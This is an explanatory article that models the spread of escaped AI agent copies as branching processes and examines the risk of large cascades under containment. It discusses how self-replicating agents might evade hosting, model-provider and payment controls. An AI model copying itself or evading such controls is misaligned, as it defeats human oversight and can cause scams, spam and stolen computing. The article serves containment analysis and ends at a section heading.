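# Containing the spread of AI copies: how large a cascade can grow when average spread is below one

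## Copies, introductions and the critical threshold

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run programs, call online services, write files and take other actions. Some agents can also start other agents. When the new agents have the same ability, the number of running copies behaves like a population, with births, deaths and family trees. Mathematicians model such populations as branching processes, and epidemiologists use the same theory to judge whether a disease that arrives in a town will spread or die out. Applied to AI, the theory suggests a simple target for containment: each copy should start fewer than one new copy on average.

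Here, a *copy* is a running instance of a model or agent that another instance started and that can start more in turn. The *introduction* is the first copy outside anyone's containment. The introduction and all its descendants form a *cascade*, whose size is the total number of copies in it, including those that have stopped. These terms closely parallel those used in medicine. In *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity from the Size Distribution*, Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith (2013) describe a primary case, which catches the infection from outside the population, and the transmission chain that follows from it.

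### Three kinds of copy

Copying the model itself takes more data and hardware than other kinds of copying. A model's *weights* are the numbers set by training, and whoever holds them can run the model without its developer's help. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters fills about a terabyte, and each new copy needs a machine with enough specialised chips to run it. Taking a file of that size from a commercial developer is hard, and some developers have added safeguards against it. Other developers publish their weights, which leaves hardware as the main obstacle. Once a copy of the weights runs on an outside machine, the developer cannot shut it down, but the machine's owner and the company that hosts it can.

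An agent that works through a hosted model can multiply without moving any weights, because the model stays on its provider's servers and each new copy is another session. The *harness*, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its requests, has to allow the new session, and it usually requires a credential. In *Reachability, Not Observation*, Takashita (2026) had a commercial coding agent list its own tools in a single session. Six of the 143 tools started another agent. According to the paper, removing those six would end the agent's ability to start others, because its general command line held no credential for spawning. The evidence comes from one session with one product, and the agent sorted the tools from their descriptions. It does show who can control the copying. The operator of the harness can refuse the request or end the session, and the model's provider can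 cut off access.

The smallest copies consist of text. OpenClaw, an open-source framework that became popular in early 2026, builds an agent from a few files containing its instructions, personality and memory, and uses whatever language model the user has connected for reasoning. The files total about 50 kilobytes, roughly one twenty-millionth of the terabyte of weights. Someone who copies them to another server, installs the framework and connects a suitable model can run a second agent with the same character and much the same aims.

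An agent that copies its own files in this way is called a *personality self-replicator*. One reason to take it seriously is that it should arrive before uncontrolled copying of weights. Current models can already move a few text files, whereas copying weights out of a laboratory takes a very capable model and a lot of hardware. Each copy still needs a server, access to a model and money for both, so the hosting company can close the server, the model provider can refuse the calls, or a payment service can freeze the account. Any of these measures could fail. An agent can change providers or use a model with public weights, a distributed hosting network may have no single owner to ask, and crypto tokens are harder to freeze than a credit card. Detecting a copy may be harder than stopping it, since from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model.

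The expected harm is closer to that of computer viruses (scams, spam, stolen computing time) than to a catastrophe. The argument is also weaker on whether copies can persist than on whether agents can copy themselves. Many attempts to have agents earn enough to support themselves have failed, and when the argument appeared in early 2026, there was no good analysis of how reliably OpenClaw agents carried out long tasks. Replication experiments can test the technical steps more easily than whether a copy would pay its bills for a month.

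### A small cascade by hand

Suppose that one file-based agent, A, slips out of its owner's control and that the following copies result.

| Copy | Generation | Started by | Copies it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | (introduction) | 3 |
| B | 1 | A | 0 |
| C | 1 | A | 2 |
| D | 1 | A | 0 |
| E | 2 | C | 0 |
| F | 2 | C | 1 |
| G | 3 | F | 0 |

The last column gives each copy's *offspring number*, which is how many copies it starts directly over its whole life. A copy's generation is its number of steps from the introduction. The three generations after A contain three, two and one copies, so the cascade ends at a size of seven, including A. Four of the seven copies started no others, and A directly started half of the other six.

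The *reproduction number*, R, is the average offspring number. The average in this cascade is six divided by seven, or 0.86, but that figure is a poor guide to R. *Characterizing superspreading potential of infectious disease* notes that in any outbreak that has ended, every case except the initial ones must be the offspring of another case in the same outbreak. A finished cascade of seven copies that began with one therefore always has an average of six sevenths, even if the true R was 1.5 and the cascade died early by luck. R is a property of the process that generates cascades, so estimating it requires many cascades, or knowledge of how often a copy tries to spread, how often it succeeds and how long it runs.

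A copy that stops early has fewer chances to start others. *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* lists the ways an infected computer stops spreading: somebody patches it, a quarantine disconnects it, or its infectious period ends because of a time limit or because it has tried to infect all its neighbours. AI copies have rough equivalents, such as a closed hosting account or an expired session. All of these lower R without blocking any copying attempts.

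### Why one is the threshold

If each copy starts R others on average, the expected number of copies is R in the first generation, R² in the second and R³ in the third. At R = 0.8, the expected number in the tenth generation is about 0.11. A cascade that is still running has at least one copy, so at most 11 cascades in 100 can last that long, and this bound falls towards zero with each further generation. At R = 1.25, the expected number in the tenth generation is more than nine and keeps growing.

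The *critical threshold* is R = 1. Below it, a process is *subcritical* and every cascade ends. At exactly 1, cascades of identical and independent copies also end, unless every copy starts exactly one other. This is because the number of running copies varies by chance and eventually reaches zero, which leaves no copies to start more. Above the threshold, the process is *supercritical*, and a cascade may grow until it runs out of targets or computing power, though it may still die early.

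Takashita simulated spawned agents with R below and above the critical threshold of 1. Each agent makes *b* attempts to start another, and the harness approves each attempt independently with probability *p*, so R = *bp* and the threshold falls at an approval rate of 1/*b*. With eight attempts per agent, no run reached 100,000 agents at R = 0.9, while 21% did at R = 1.1 and 97% did at R = 3. Takashita acknowledges that approvals would no longer be independent if the harness's decisions depended on its earlier refusals.

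Aiming for R below one is attractive because a designer does not have to prevent every act of copying, which may be impossible, or find the last surviving copy. In Takashita's model, a harness can approve one in nine spawn requests from agents that make eight attempts each, and every cascade still ends.

### From surnames to worms

The mathematics comes from a question about surnames that Watson and Galton took up in 1874 in *On the Probability of the Extinction of Families*. Once-common names kept vanishing, and some writers had concluded that comfort and intellect reduced fertility. Alphonse de Candolle had pointed out that chance alone also extinguishes families, so vanished names are not evidence of lower fertility until one knows how many of them chance would remove. Galton tried to work this out by hand, starting with 10,000 persons, and gave up. He put the problem to the readers of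 the *Educational Times*, received a wrong answer, and turned to his friend the Rev. H. W. Watson. Watson assumed that generations do not overlap and that the proportions of men with no sons, one son, two sons and so on stay the same in every generation. Neither he nor Galton claimed that either assumption was correct. In one of Watson's examples, men have 1.25 sons on average, and 237 names in 1,000 disappear in the first generation and 533 by the tenth. Their paper concludes that all the names must eventually disappear, but the number lost levels off near 553, so about 45% of the names survive indefinitely. The equation for the final level has two solutions, and Watson took the wrong one. The French statistician I. J. Bienaymé had published the correct answer in 1845.

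The idea of a critical threshold entered epidemiology through the study of malaria. In *How mathematical epidemiology became a field of biology*, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2015) credit Ronald Ross with the insight that malaria can be stopped without killing every mosquito, provided the number of mosquitoes per person falls below a critical level. The number R is modelled on a measure from demography, where Dublin and Lotka, according to *Modeling R0 for Pathogens with Environmental Transmission*, counted the daughters born to one woman during her lifetime. George Macdonald applied the idea to malaria in 1952, according to Sharma, Sharma and Singh (2023) in *Etymologia*. Epidemiologists now distinguish the basic reproduction number, for a population in which everyone is susceptible, from the effective reproduction number, which applies once part of the population has already had the infection.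 The effective number is the useful one for AI copies because containment depends on the average spread under the controls actually in force.

The same theory applies to computer viruses and to worms, which are programs that spread over a network without human help. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), an IBM study of incidents in a large sample of PCs, found that only a small fraction of known viruses turned up in practice, partly because many were below the epidemic threshold. The Slammer worm was clearly above it. According to *Global Spread of Infectious Diseases*, it infected 75,000 machines in less than half an hour on 25 January 2003. Even when a worm spreads widely, most infected machines pass it to few others or none. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) derives an infection tree in which half of the machines infect no others and over 98%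 infect at most five, while a few infect many. The average in that tree is about one, as in any large finished cascade, so it can't be used to work out how fast the worm spread at the start.

### What an average below one leaves open

In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi used a branching process to derive the condition under which a worm dies out and the probability that the total number of infected machines stays below a given level. For AI copies, most attention goes to whether the spread will die out, and it is easy to neglect how many machines are infected before it does.

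R determines the average size of a cascade. Summing the generations gives 1 + R + R² + …, which equals 1/(1 − R) when R is below one. The average is therefore two copies at R = 0.5, ten at 0.9, and a hundred at 0.99. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) derives the same expression for what each new unauthorized arrival adds. In Cadotte's example, a company lets a coding agent copy itself for large jobs. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes, and a small fraction start spawning outside the permitted environment. Cadotte warns that even though each unauthorized lineage dies out, if the permitted population keeps growing, it keeps supplying new introductions, and the expected number of unauthorized copies grows without bound.

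Even for a single introduction, the average cascade size is a limited summary, because two probability distributions can have the same average but assign very different probabilities to large cascades. A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to every possible outcome, here every cascade size from one upwards. Its *tail* is the part covering the large, rare sizes. *Tail risk* is the probability that a cascade exceeds some stated large size, calculated by adding the probabilities of all sizes above it.

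R can equal 0.9 under either a steady or a bursty rule. Under the steady rule, each copy has a 90% chance of starting one other copy and otherwise starts none. Under the bursty rule, each copy has a 1% chance of starting 90 copies and otherwise starts none. The average cascade size is ten copies in both cases. Reaching 91 copies takes 90 successes in a row under the steady rule, which happens in about one in 13,000 introductions, but it happens in one in 100 under the bursty rule. An average size of ten guarantees only that at most one cascade in 100 reaches 1,000 copies, and few operators would accept that as a safety margin.

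This is a reason to hesitate over Takashita's remark that "denial is unnecessary" below the threshold. The remark is fair if unlimited growth is the only outcome to avoid. But in the simulations, a run counted as an escape only once it reached 100,000 agents, so a cascade that stopped at 5,000 would have counted as contained. Those 5,000 uncontrolled agents could do a lot of damage before the last of them stopped.

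Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, who estimate an R of about 0.30 from 1980s data on human monkeypox, calculate how large a chain of infections chance alone could produce. Health officials can use this to tell an unlucky run from a virus that has become more transmissible. The size depends on how unevenly cases spread the infection. When spread is more uneven, larger chains are compatible with the same R, so an official who assumes even spread will raise false alarms. A designer of AI containment who makes the same assumption will underestimate how likely large cascades are, which is a more dangerous error.

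## The size of a cascade when copies spread evenly

Copies spread evenly when they all have the same ability and opportunity to spread. One copy may still start three others while another starts none, but only by chance. Few real processes spread this evenly, but the even case has an exact solution, which gives a baseline for judging the others.

The baseline model is the Galton–Watson process. It assumes that each copy's number of offspring follows the same distribution, independently of the others, and that targets and computing power never run out. Harris (1948), in *Branching Processes*, studied the number of individuals in each generation. For containment, the total over all generations, called the cascade size T, is more useful.

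The model also needs an offspring distribution, usually the *Poisson distribution*. This applies when there are many independent opportunities, each with a small chance of success, as when a copy tries thousands of machines and occasionally gets into one. The probability of exactly k offspring is e^(−R) R^k / k!, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. At R = 0.8, 45% of copies start no others, 36% start one, 14% start two and just under 5% start three or more.

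The *variance* of a number is its average squared distance from its mean. For a Poisson number, the variance equals the mean, so it is 0.90 when R = 0.9. Takashita's spawning agents make a fixed number of attempts, so their offspring numbers vary slightly less. With eight attempts and the same R, the variance is 0.80. The Poisson model therefore slightly overstates the chance of the very largest cascades.

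### The mean and variance of cascade size

A cascade consists of the introduction plus one smaller cascade for each copy the introduction starts. Each smaller cascade has the same size distribution as the whole, because every copy follows the same rules. If M is the average size, then M = 1 + RM, so M = 1/(1 − R), the same answer as adding up the generations.

The variance follows from the same split. The size varies partly because the number of smaller cascades varies and partly because their own sizes do. Let σ² be the variance of the offspring number and V the variance of the cascade size. Each extra offspring adds M copies on average, so variation in the number of smaller cascades contributes σ²M². There are R smaller cascades on average, each with variance V, so variation in their sizes contributes RV. Hence V = σ²M² + RV, and

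V = σ²/(1 − R)³.

When the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution, σ² equals R. At R = 0.9, the average cascade size is ten copies, with a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30. The steady and bursty rules described earlier also give an average of ten, but their values of σ² are 0.09 and about 80, so the standard deviations of cascade size are 9.5 and 283.

The cube in the formula means that the variance grows much faster with R than the average does. Raising R from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the average size but multiplies the variance by nine.

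### The chance of take-off

Both formulas break down at R = 1, where the average size becomes infinite even though every cascade still ends. Above that point some cascades *take off*, meaning that they would grow without limit if targets and computing power never ran out. Mathematicians find the probability of take-off with a *generating function*, which packs the whole offspring distribution into one expression:

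g(s) = p₀ + p₁s + p₂s² + p₃s³ + …

Here p₀ is the probability that a copy has no offspring, p₁ the probability that it has one, and so on. Suppose each new copy's line of descent dies out with probability s. If a copy has k offspring, all k lines die out with probability s^k. Averaging over k gives g(s), the probability that every line a copy starts will die out.

Let uₙ be the probability that generation n is empty. Generation 0 contains the introduction, so u₀ = 0. Generation n + 1 is empty exactly when none of the introduction's offspring has descendants n generations later, so uₙ₊₁ = g(uₙ). Starting from u₀ = 0, this gives a rising sequence, and *A random walk among random graphs* (2024) shows that it converges to the smallest solution q of q = g(q). The probability of extinction is q, and the probability of take-off is 1 − q.

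The value 1 always solves the equation, because the probabilities p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on add up to one. Whether a smaller solution exists depends on R, the slope of g at 1. Because the graph of g curves upwards, it meets the diagonal only at 1 if R is no more than one, and extinction is then certain (apart from the trivial case of exactly one offspring each). If R is greater than one, the graph also crosses the diagonal at a smaller value, and the sequence converges to that value.

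For Poisson offspring, g(s) = e^(R(s − 1)), and the take-off probability is 18% at R = 1.1, 37% at R = 1.25 and 94% at R = 3. For agents with a limited number of attempts, Takashita lists probabilities at R = 1.1 of 33% with two attempts, 23% with four and 20% with eight. The probability falls toward the Poisson value as the number of attempts rises.

Takashita's table wrongly lists a take-off probability of 1.9% for agents with two attempts when R is exactly 1. The true value is zero. The recursion gives 1.9% after about 200 steps, so the calculation probably stopped there. About one in 50 of these cascades would still be running after 200 generations, even though all of them end eventually.

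Cascades can also die out when R is above one, and these are hard to tell apart from subcritical ones. According to *Markovian loop clusters on the complete graph and coagulation equations* (2013), a supercritical process that becomes extinct behaves exactly like a subcritical process with generating function g(qs)/q, where g is the original offspring generating function and q is the probability of extinction. If the offspring are Poisson with mean R, the subcritical process is also Poisson, with mean Rq. At R = 1.25, q is 0.63, so the cascades that die out have the same size distribution as all cascades at R = 0.79. A security team that has seen only small, finished cascades therefore cannot conclude from their sizes alone that R is below one. It also has to know how many introductions there were and that none of them kept spreading.

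### The exact probability of each size

An investigator can work through a cascade one copy at a time, keeping a list of the copies still to examine. The list starts with only the introduction. After examining a copy, the investigator crosses it off and adds its offspring. The work ends when the list is empty, by which point the investigator has examined T copies.

The n copies of a finished cascade always have n − 1 offspring in all. That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the list might run out before the investigator reaches the nth copy. The *Otter–Dwass formula* corrects for this with a factor of 1/n:

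P(T = n) = (1/n) × P(n copies have n − 1 offspring in all).

The seven-copy cascade from the previous section shows where the factor comes from. Its copies, A to G, had 3, 0, 2, 0, 0, 1 and 0 offspring. As the investigator works through them, the list's length goes 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0. The sequence of offspring numbers can be rotated to start with any copy, wrapping round at the end. If it starts with any of the four zeros, the list is empty after one copy. If it starts with C's 2, the list is empty after three copies, and if it starts with F's 1, after two. Only one of the seven rotations, the original order, lasts for all seven copies.

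Likewise, any sequence of n offspring numbers that add up to n − 1 has exactly one rotation that forms a real cascade. To find it, we track the length of the list, allowing it to go negative, and start with the copy after the one where the length first reaches its lowest value. Because the copies are independent and identical, all n rotations are equally likely, so exactly 1/n of the probability of these sequences belongs to those that form a real cascade. *A random walk among random graphs* proves this rotation argument, called the cycle lemma.

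*Random subgraphs of the 2D Hamming graph* (2008) credits Otter with the formula for a single ancestor and Dwass with the extension to several. If r copies escape together, the factor becomes r/n and the required number of offspring becomes n − r. The formula then applies to the combined size of the r cascades.

With Poisson offspring the remaining probability is easy to calculate, because the offspring of n copies together also follow a Poisson distribution, with mean Rn. Putting this into the formula gives

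P(T = n) = e^(−Rn) (Rn)^(n−1) / n!

This is the *Borel distribution*. The probability that the introduction starts no copies is e^(−R), and the probability that the cascade stops at two is Re^(−2R).

### The cut-off

The factorial hides how fast these probabilities fall. Stirling's approximation to n! gives a clearer form for large n:

P(T = n) ≈ n^(−3/2) e^(−n/c) / (R√(2π)), where c = 1/(R − 1 − ln R).

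The constant c is the *cut-off size*. For sizes well below c, the probability falls roughly as n^(−3/2), so a cascade ten times as large is about 32 times less likely. For sizes well above c, the exponential factor makes the probability fall much faster, and larger cascades soon become extremely rare.

The power of n combines a factor of 1/n from the rotations with a factor of 1/√n from the total number of offspring. This total varies randomly over a range whose width grows in proportion to √n, so the probability that it equals one exact value shrinks as 1/√n.

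The exponential factor arises because a large cascade needs sustained luck. In a finished cascade of 1,000 copies, the average offspring number is 0.999, whatever R was. If R is 0.8, those copies had about 200 more offspring than expected. Such luck is less likely to last in a longer cascade. At R = 0.8, each further copy multiplies the probability by about 0.977, in addition to the slower decline from n^(−3/2). Over 43 further copies, the factors of 0.977 multiply to about 0.37, or 1/e.

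Large cascades become more likely as R approaches one. The penalty for each further copy is roughly proportional to the square of the gap between R and one, so the cut-off is approximately 2/(1 − R)². Halving the gap doubles the average cascade size but roughly quadruples the cut-off. The table gives the results for Poisson offspring, calculated from the formulas above.

| R | Average size | Standard deviation | Cut-off size | Chance of 100 or more copies | Chance of 1,000 or more |
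|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 in 100 billion | negligible |
| 0.8 | 5 | 10 | 43 | 0.14% | 6 in 100 trillion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 187 | 1.7% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 87 | 773 | 4.1% | 0.15% |
| 1 | infinite | infinite | none | 8.0% | 2.5% |

At R = 0.9, the average alone guaranteed only that at most one cascade in 100 would reach 1,000 copies. With independent copies and Poisson offspring, the chance is a thousand times smaller. At the critical threshold, shown in the last row, a cascade is still certain to end. But no exponential factor reduces the chance of a large cascade there, so about 0.8% of cascades reach 10,000 copies before ending.

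The general shape does not depend on the Poisson assumption. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) states a theorem by Otter that gives the same form, n^(−3/2) multiplied by an exponential, for a broad class of offspring distributions, each with its own cut-off. The class includes the negative binomial, the standard model of uneven spread. It excludes some distributions in which very large offspring numbers are too common, and for those the probability of a huge cascade may fall much more slowly.

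### A worked example at R = 0.8

Suppose the controls on a group of agents hold R at 0.8, and the number of offspring per copy follows a Poisson distribution. The size of the cascade then follows a Borel distribution. The average cascade has 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 copies. The variance is 0.8/0.2³ = 100, so the standard deviation is 10.

| Cascade size | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 (no further copies) | 44.9% |
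| 2 | 16.2% |
| 3 to 5 | 18.2% |
| 6 to 9 | 8.5% |
| 10 to 49 | 11.3% |
| 50 to 99 | 0.9% |
| 100 to 499 | 0.14% |
| 500 or more | 1.6 in 100 million |

Nearly four in five cascades are no larger than the average, because a minority of much larger ones raises it. About one cascade in 700 reaches 100 copies, and these cascades contain 3.7% of all the copies that ever run. Their average final size is about 130 copies.

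Assuming a normal distribution would badly underestimate the chance of a large cascade. A size of 100 is 9.5 standard deviations above the average, and a normal distribution would put the chance of reaching it at around one in 10²¹. The actual chance is 0.14%. Calculating it takes the full distribution, because the mean and variance alone guarantee only that the chance is no more than 1.1%.

The risk of a large cascade grows with the number of introductions. If each introduction has a one in 700 chance of starting a cascade that reaches 100 copies, the chance that at least one of 100 independent introductions does so is 13%.

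The figure for 500 copies, 1.6 in 100 million, needs more caution because 500 is so far beyond the cut-off that the chance is extremely sensitive to R. If the controls actually hold R at 0.9 instead of 0.8, the chance of 500 or more copies is about one in 2,900, some 20,000 times higher. Quoting the lower figure requires being very sure that R is 0.8 and that the copies are independent.

### Finite targets and computing power

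The supply of real targets is limited. If each machine can host a copy only once, any attempt on a machine the cascade has already used is wasted, so the limited supply can only make the cascade smaller. *Critical behavior in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2009) uses this kind of comparison for random networks, where the cluster of points connected to a randomly chosen point is no more likely to exceed any given size than the total population of a suitable branching process. The model with unlimited targets therefore gives a safe upper bound on the size of subcritical cascades of independent copies.

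The bound is also usually tight. If 100 copies land at random among a million equally accessible machines, the chance that at least two land on the same machine is about 0.5%. At R = 0.8, running out of targets makes almost no difference to the probabilities unless the copies can reach only a few hundred machines.

The finite number of targets matters much more after take-off. Suppose every machine is equally accessible, each can host a copy only once, and the cascade eventually reaches a fraction z of them. With Poisson offspring, the probability that no attempt reaches a given machine is e^(−Rz), so 1 − z = e^(−Rz). The take-off probability satisfies the same equation, so at R = 1.25 a single introduction has a 37% chance of taking off, and if it does, it reaches about 37% of the machines.

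A limit on computing power works differently, because a machine that finishes running one copy can often run another. Room for 1,000 copies limits how many can run at once, not how many run over the life of the cascade. Subcritical cascades will seldom fill that space. A supercritical one may fill it and stay close to the limit for a long time, with new copies replacing those that stop. Scarce hardware would then slow the spread but not end it, and the total would keep rising.

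### From generations to days

The distribution of T is the same whether copies start others within minutes or after several weeks, as long as the offspring distribution stays the same. To convert generations into days, one needs the *generation time*, the interval between the start of a copy and the start of its offspring.

At R = 0.8, the recursion for uₙ shows that 36% of cascades reach the second generation, 13% the fifth and 3.7% the tenth. The simple bound from the average allowed up to 11% to reach the tenth. Fewer than 1% reach the sixteenth, which starts after 16 hours if each generation takes one hour and after 48 days if each takes three days. The expected number of copies is the same in both cases, but the operator may have to watch for the slower cascade for about seven weeks.

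Above the threshold, the generation time also determines how long defenders have to respond. In Takashita's simulations at R = 3, the runs that escaped took a median of 11 generations to reach 100,000 agents. That is less than two hours if a generation takes ten minutes, and 11 weeks if it takes a week.

In practice, speed and R are often linked. Suppose a hosting company finds and removes each copy two days after it starts, and a copy starts another every two and a half days on average. R is then 0.8. If copies start others twice as often and the company still takes two days to remove each one, R rises to 1.6 and the cascade can keep growing.

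## When a few copies do most of the spreading

Real copies differ in their opportunities to spread as well as their luck. One copy might inherit an administrator's credentials while another has a guest account. One might land on a server that connects to hundreds of other machines, or on hardware fast enough to run many attempts at once. One might run for a month while a hosting company removes another within an hour.

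Statisticians call this extra variation *overdispersion*, meaning that offspring numbers vary more than they would by chance if every copy had the same average. You can't calculate it from R, as the steady and bursty rules showed.

### Giving each copy its own average

The usual model comes from epidemiology. *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* (Lloyd-Smith and colleagues, *Nature*, 2005) gives each infected person an individual reproductive number, ν, the number of people that person would infect on average. ν varies between people according to a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions for positive quantities. The number of people actually infected then follows a Poisson distribution with mean ν. For an AI copy, ν would reflect the combined effect of its access rights, host, computing power and lifetime, and the Poisson step would represent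 chance.

Together the two steps give a *negative binomial distribution*, which has two parameters, the mean R and the *dispersion parameter* k. Its variance is

σ² = R + R²/k.

The first term is the Poisson variance, and the second is the variance of ν. As k grows, the second term approaches zero and the distribution approaches the even case. When k is small, most copies have a ν close to zero and a few have a very large one.

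The value k = 1 can arise even when all copies are equally capable. If they all spread at the same steady rate and defenders are equally likely to remove a copy in any hour of its life, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution, which is the gamma distribution with k = 1. Differences in age can have the same effect. The infection tree in *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* closely matches a negative binomial with k = 1 and a mean of one, a distribution that gives 50% of machines no offspring and 98.4% at most five.

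Further differences between copies lower k, and together they can make ν very uneven even if none of them is extreme. The *coefficient of variation* of ν, its standard deviation divided by its mean, is 1/√k. Suppose that lifetime, access and connections each multiply a copy's ν by an independent factor with a coefficient of variation of one. Lifetime alone gives k = 1. Lifetime and access together give ν the same variance as k = 1/3, and all three give the same variance as k = 1/7. The last two values match only the variance, because the product no longer follows a gamma distribution exactly.

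Some diseases are about this uneven. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* gives an early estimate of k near 0.1 for Covid-19, with a range of 0.05 to 0.2 if R was 2.5. *Lockdowns exert selection pressure on overdispersion of SARS-CoV-2 variants* gives 0.16 for the first SARS virus and 0.26 for MERS. It also gives a rule of thumb: a small k roughly equals the share of cases that cause 80% of new infections. The rule works fairly well when R is below one too. At R = 0.8 and k = 0.1, about 8.5% of copies start 80% of further copies, compared with 39% in the even case.

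Only measuring AI agents can establish their k. Still, these figures make k = 0.1 a severe but plausible test case.

### The cascade-size formula with k

The Otter–Dwass formula still applies, provided each copy draws its own ν independently from the same gamma distribution. The offspring of n copies together then follow a negative binomial distribution with mean nR and dispersion parameter nk. Taking the probability that they number n − 1, and dividing by n, gives the size formula of Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith, which Funk and Azam, in *Theoretical background for epichains*, write out as

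P(T = n) = [Γ(kn + n − 1) / (Γ(kn) Γ(n + 1))] × (R/k)^(n−1) / (1 + R/k)^(kn+n−1).

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, so that Γ(n + 1) = n! for whole n. For n = 1 the formula reduces to (1 + R/k)^(−k), the probability that the introduction starts no copies. Funk and Azam give a separate formula for the case where ν varies between cascades but is the same for every copy within a cascade.

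The cut-off size comes from asking what happens to this probability when n grows by one. For large n, Stirling's approximation shows that the gamma functions together contribute a factor of (k + 1)^(k+1)/k^k. The remaining terms contribute (R/k)/(1 + R/k)^(k+1). Multiplied together, they simplify to

R × [(k + 1)/(k + R)]^(k+1),

which is less than one whenever R is below one. The slower n^(−3/2) decline is the same as in the even case, and the cut-off size is

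c = 1 / [−ln R − (k + 1) ln((k + 1)/(k + R))].

If k is very large, this cut-off becomes the Poisson one, 1/(R − 1 − ln R). When R is close to 1, it is approximately 2(1 + 1/k)/(1 − R)², so uneven spread multiplies the cut-off by about 1 + 1/k, or 11 when k = 0.1. A large cascade needs sustained luck, which is less surprising when offspring numbers vary widely.

### The same R, a different tail

At R = 0.8, the average cascade has five copies whatever the value of k. With k = 0.1, the offspring variance is 0.8 + 0.64/0.1 = 7.2, so the cascade size has a variance of 7.2/0.2³ = 900 and a standard deviation of 30, compared with 10 in the even case. The cut-off rises from 43 copies to 416.

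| Cascade size | Even spread | k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no further copies) | 44.9% | 80.3% |
| 2 | 16.2% | 5.7% |
| 3 to 5 | 18.2% | 5.4% |
| 6 to 9 | 8.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 to 49 | 11.3% | 4.3% |
| 50 to 99 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 100 to 499 | 0.14% | 0.82% |
| 500 or more | 1.6 in 100 million | 0.07% |

Uneven spread makes a cascade less likely to reach sizes below about 30 copies and more likely to reach larger ones. With uneven spread, four introductions in five produce no further copies, and only 6% reach ten copies, half as many as with even spread. The chance of reaching around 30 copies is about 2.7% in both cases. A cascade of 100 or more copies is six times as likely with uneven spread, and one of 500 or more is about 45,000 times as likely. An operator who knew R exactly but wrongly assumed even spread would misjudge the chance of reaching 500 copies by more than an operator who mistook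 an R of 0.9 for 0.8.

With k = 0.1, the rare cascades of at least 100 copies account for 43% of all the copies that ever run, compared with 3.7% in the even case. A hundred independent introductions have a 59% chance of producing at least one cascade that large, compared with 13% when spread is even.

A record without large cascades is therefore weak evidence of safety. With k = 0.1, ten introductions in a row all stay below ten copies slightly more than half the time, and an operator who saw this could easily conclude that the controls keep cascades that small.

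Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith found a milder version of this pattern for monkeypox, where R is about 0.30 and k about a third. With those values, the largest of 100 transmission chains has a 95% chance of having fewer than 17 cases and a 99.9% chance of having fewer than 31. If spread is assumed to be even, those limits fall to 10 and 16. The gap is narrower than in the AI example mainly because R is much further below one.

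### The reversal at the threshold

When R is above one, uneven spread makes take-off less likely. For negative binomial offspring, the extinction probability q is the smallest solution of q = (1 + R(1 − q)/k)^(−k), and the take-off probability is 1 − q. At R = 1.5, the take-off probability is 58% for even spread and about 7% for k = 0.1. The table compares these probabilities with the chance of a large cascade at R = 0.8.

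| k | Take-off at R = 1.5 | Cut-off at R = 0.8 | 100 or more copies at R = 0.8 | 500 or more at R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 58% | 43 | 0.14% | 1.6 in 100 million |
| 1 | 33% | 80 | 0.40% | 4 in a million |
| 0.5 | 23% | 118 | 0.57% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 7% | 416 | 0.90% | 0.07% |
| 0.01 | 0.8% | 3,767 | 0.57% | 0.17% |

Whether a cascade takes off depends largely on the first few copies. At R = 1.5 and k = 0.1, 76% of copies start no others, so most cascades stop before a prolific copy appears. The cascades that take off are larger, because the expected number of copies in each generation is the same for every k. If only 7% of cascades supply nearly all of those copies instead of 58%, each must contribute eight or nine times as many. A low take-off probability does not protect an operator for long, because ten independent introductions at k = 0.1 have about an even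 chance of producing at least one take-off.

When R is below one, the average cascade size is fixed at 1/(1 − R), so if more cascades stop at a single copy, the others must be larger on average. *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* likewise concludes that when disease transmission varies between individuals, large outbreaks can occur even if R is less than one.

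The reversal depends on what counts as large. Unevenness lowers the probability of sizes well below the cut-off by a factor of roughly √(1 + 1/k), but it also raises the cut-off. For moderate sizes, the first effect can outweigh the second. At R = 0.9, the chance of 100 or more copies is almost the same for even spread (1.7%) and for k = 0.1 (1.6%), but the chance of 1,000 or more rises from one in 100,000 to about one in 650. At exactly R = 1 there is no cut-off, and unevenness reduces the chance of reaching 100 copies from 8.0% to 2.4%.

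For the same reason, the smallest k is not always the most dangerous. In the table, the chance of 100 copies is higher at k = 0.1 than at k = 0.01, where 96% of introductions produce no further copies. The chance of 500 copies keeps rising as k falls to 0.01. A designer who is unsure of k should therefore decide what cascade size would do serious harm, then find the k that makes it most likely.

### How much depends on the negative binomial

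Lloyd-Smith and colleagues chose the gamma distribution partly for convenience, and AI copies may not follow it. A very different distribution with the same mean and variance makes a useful test. Suppose there are only two kinds of copy. Ten in eleven cannot spread, and the rest each start 8.8 others on average, with Poisson variation. R is still 0.8 and the variance is still 7.2.

The cut-off is then about 389 instead of 416. The chance of 100 or more copies is a little under 1%, and the chance of 500 or more is still 0.07%. The exact shape of the distribution makes little difference here because very large offspring numbers are extremely rare under both distributions. An operator who knows the mean and variance of the offspring numbers therefore knows most of what determines the tail.

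A real process can also break the model's other assumptions. Every version Blumberg and Lloyd-Smith fitted to the monkeypox data predicted more long chains than health workers had observed. The two researchers suggest that households may have run out of people to infect, though they could not tell from the data. Such local shortages make the formula too pessimistic. It becomes too optimistic if prolific copies tend to start other prolific copies, because each copy's ν would then depend on the ν of the copy that started it.

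### When one copy makes the cascade

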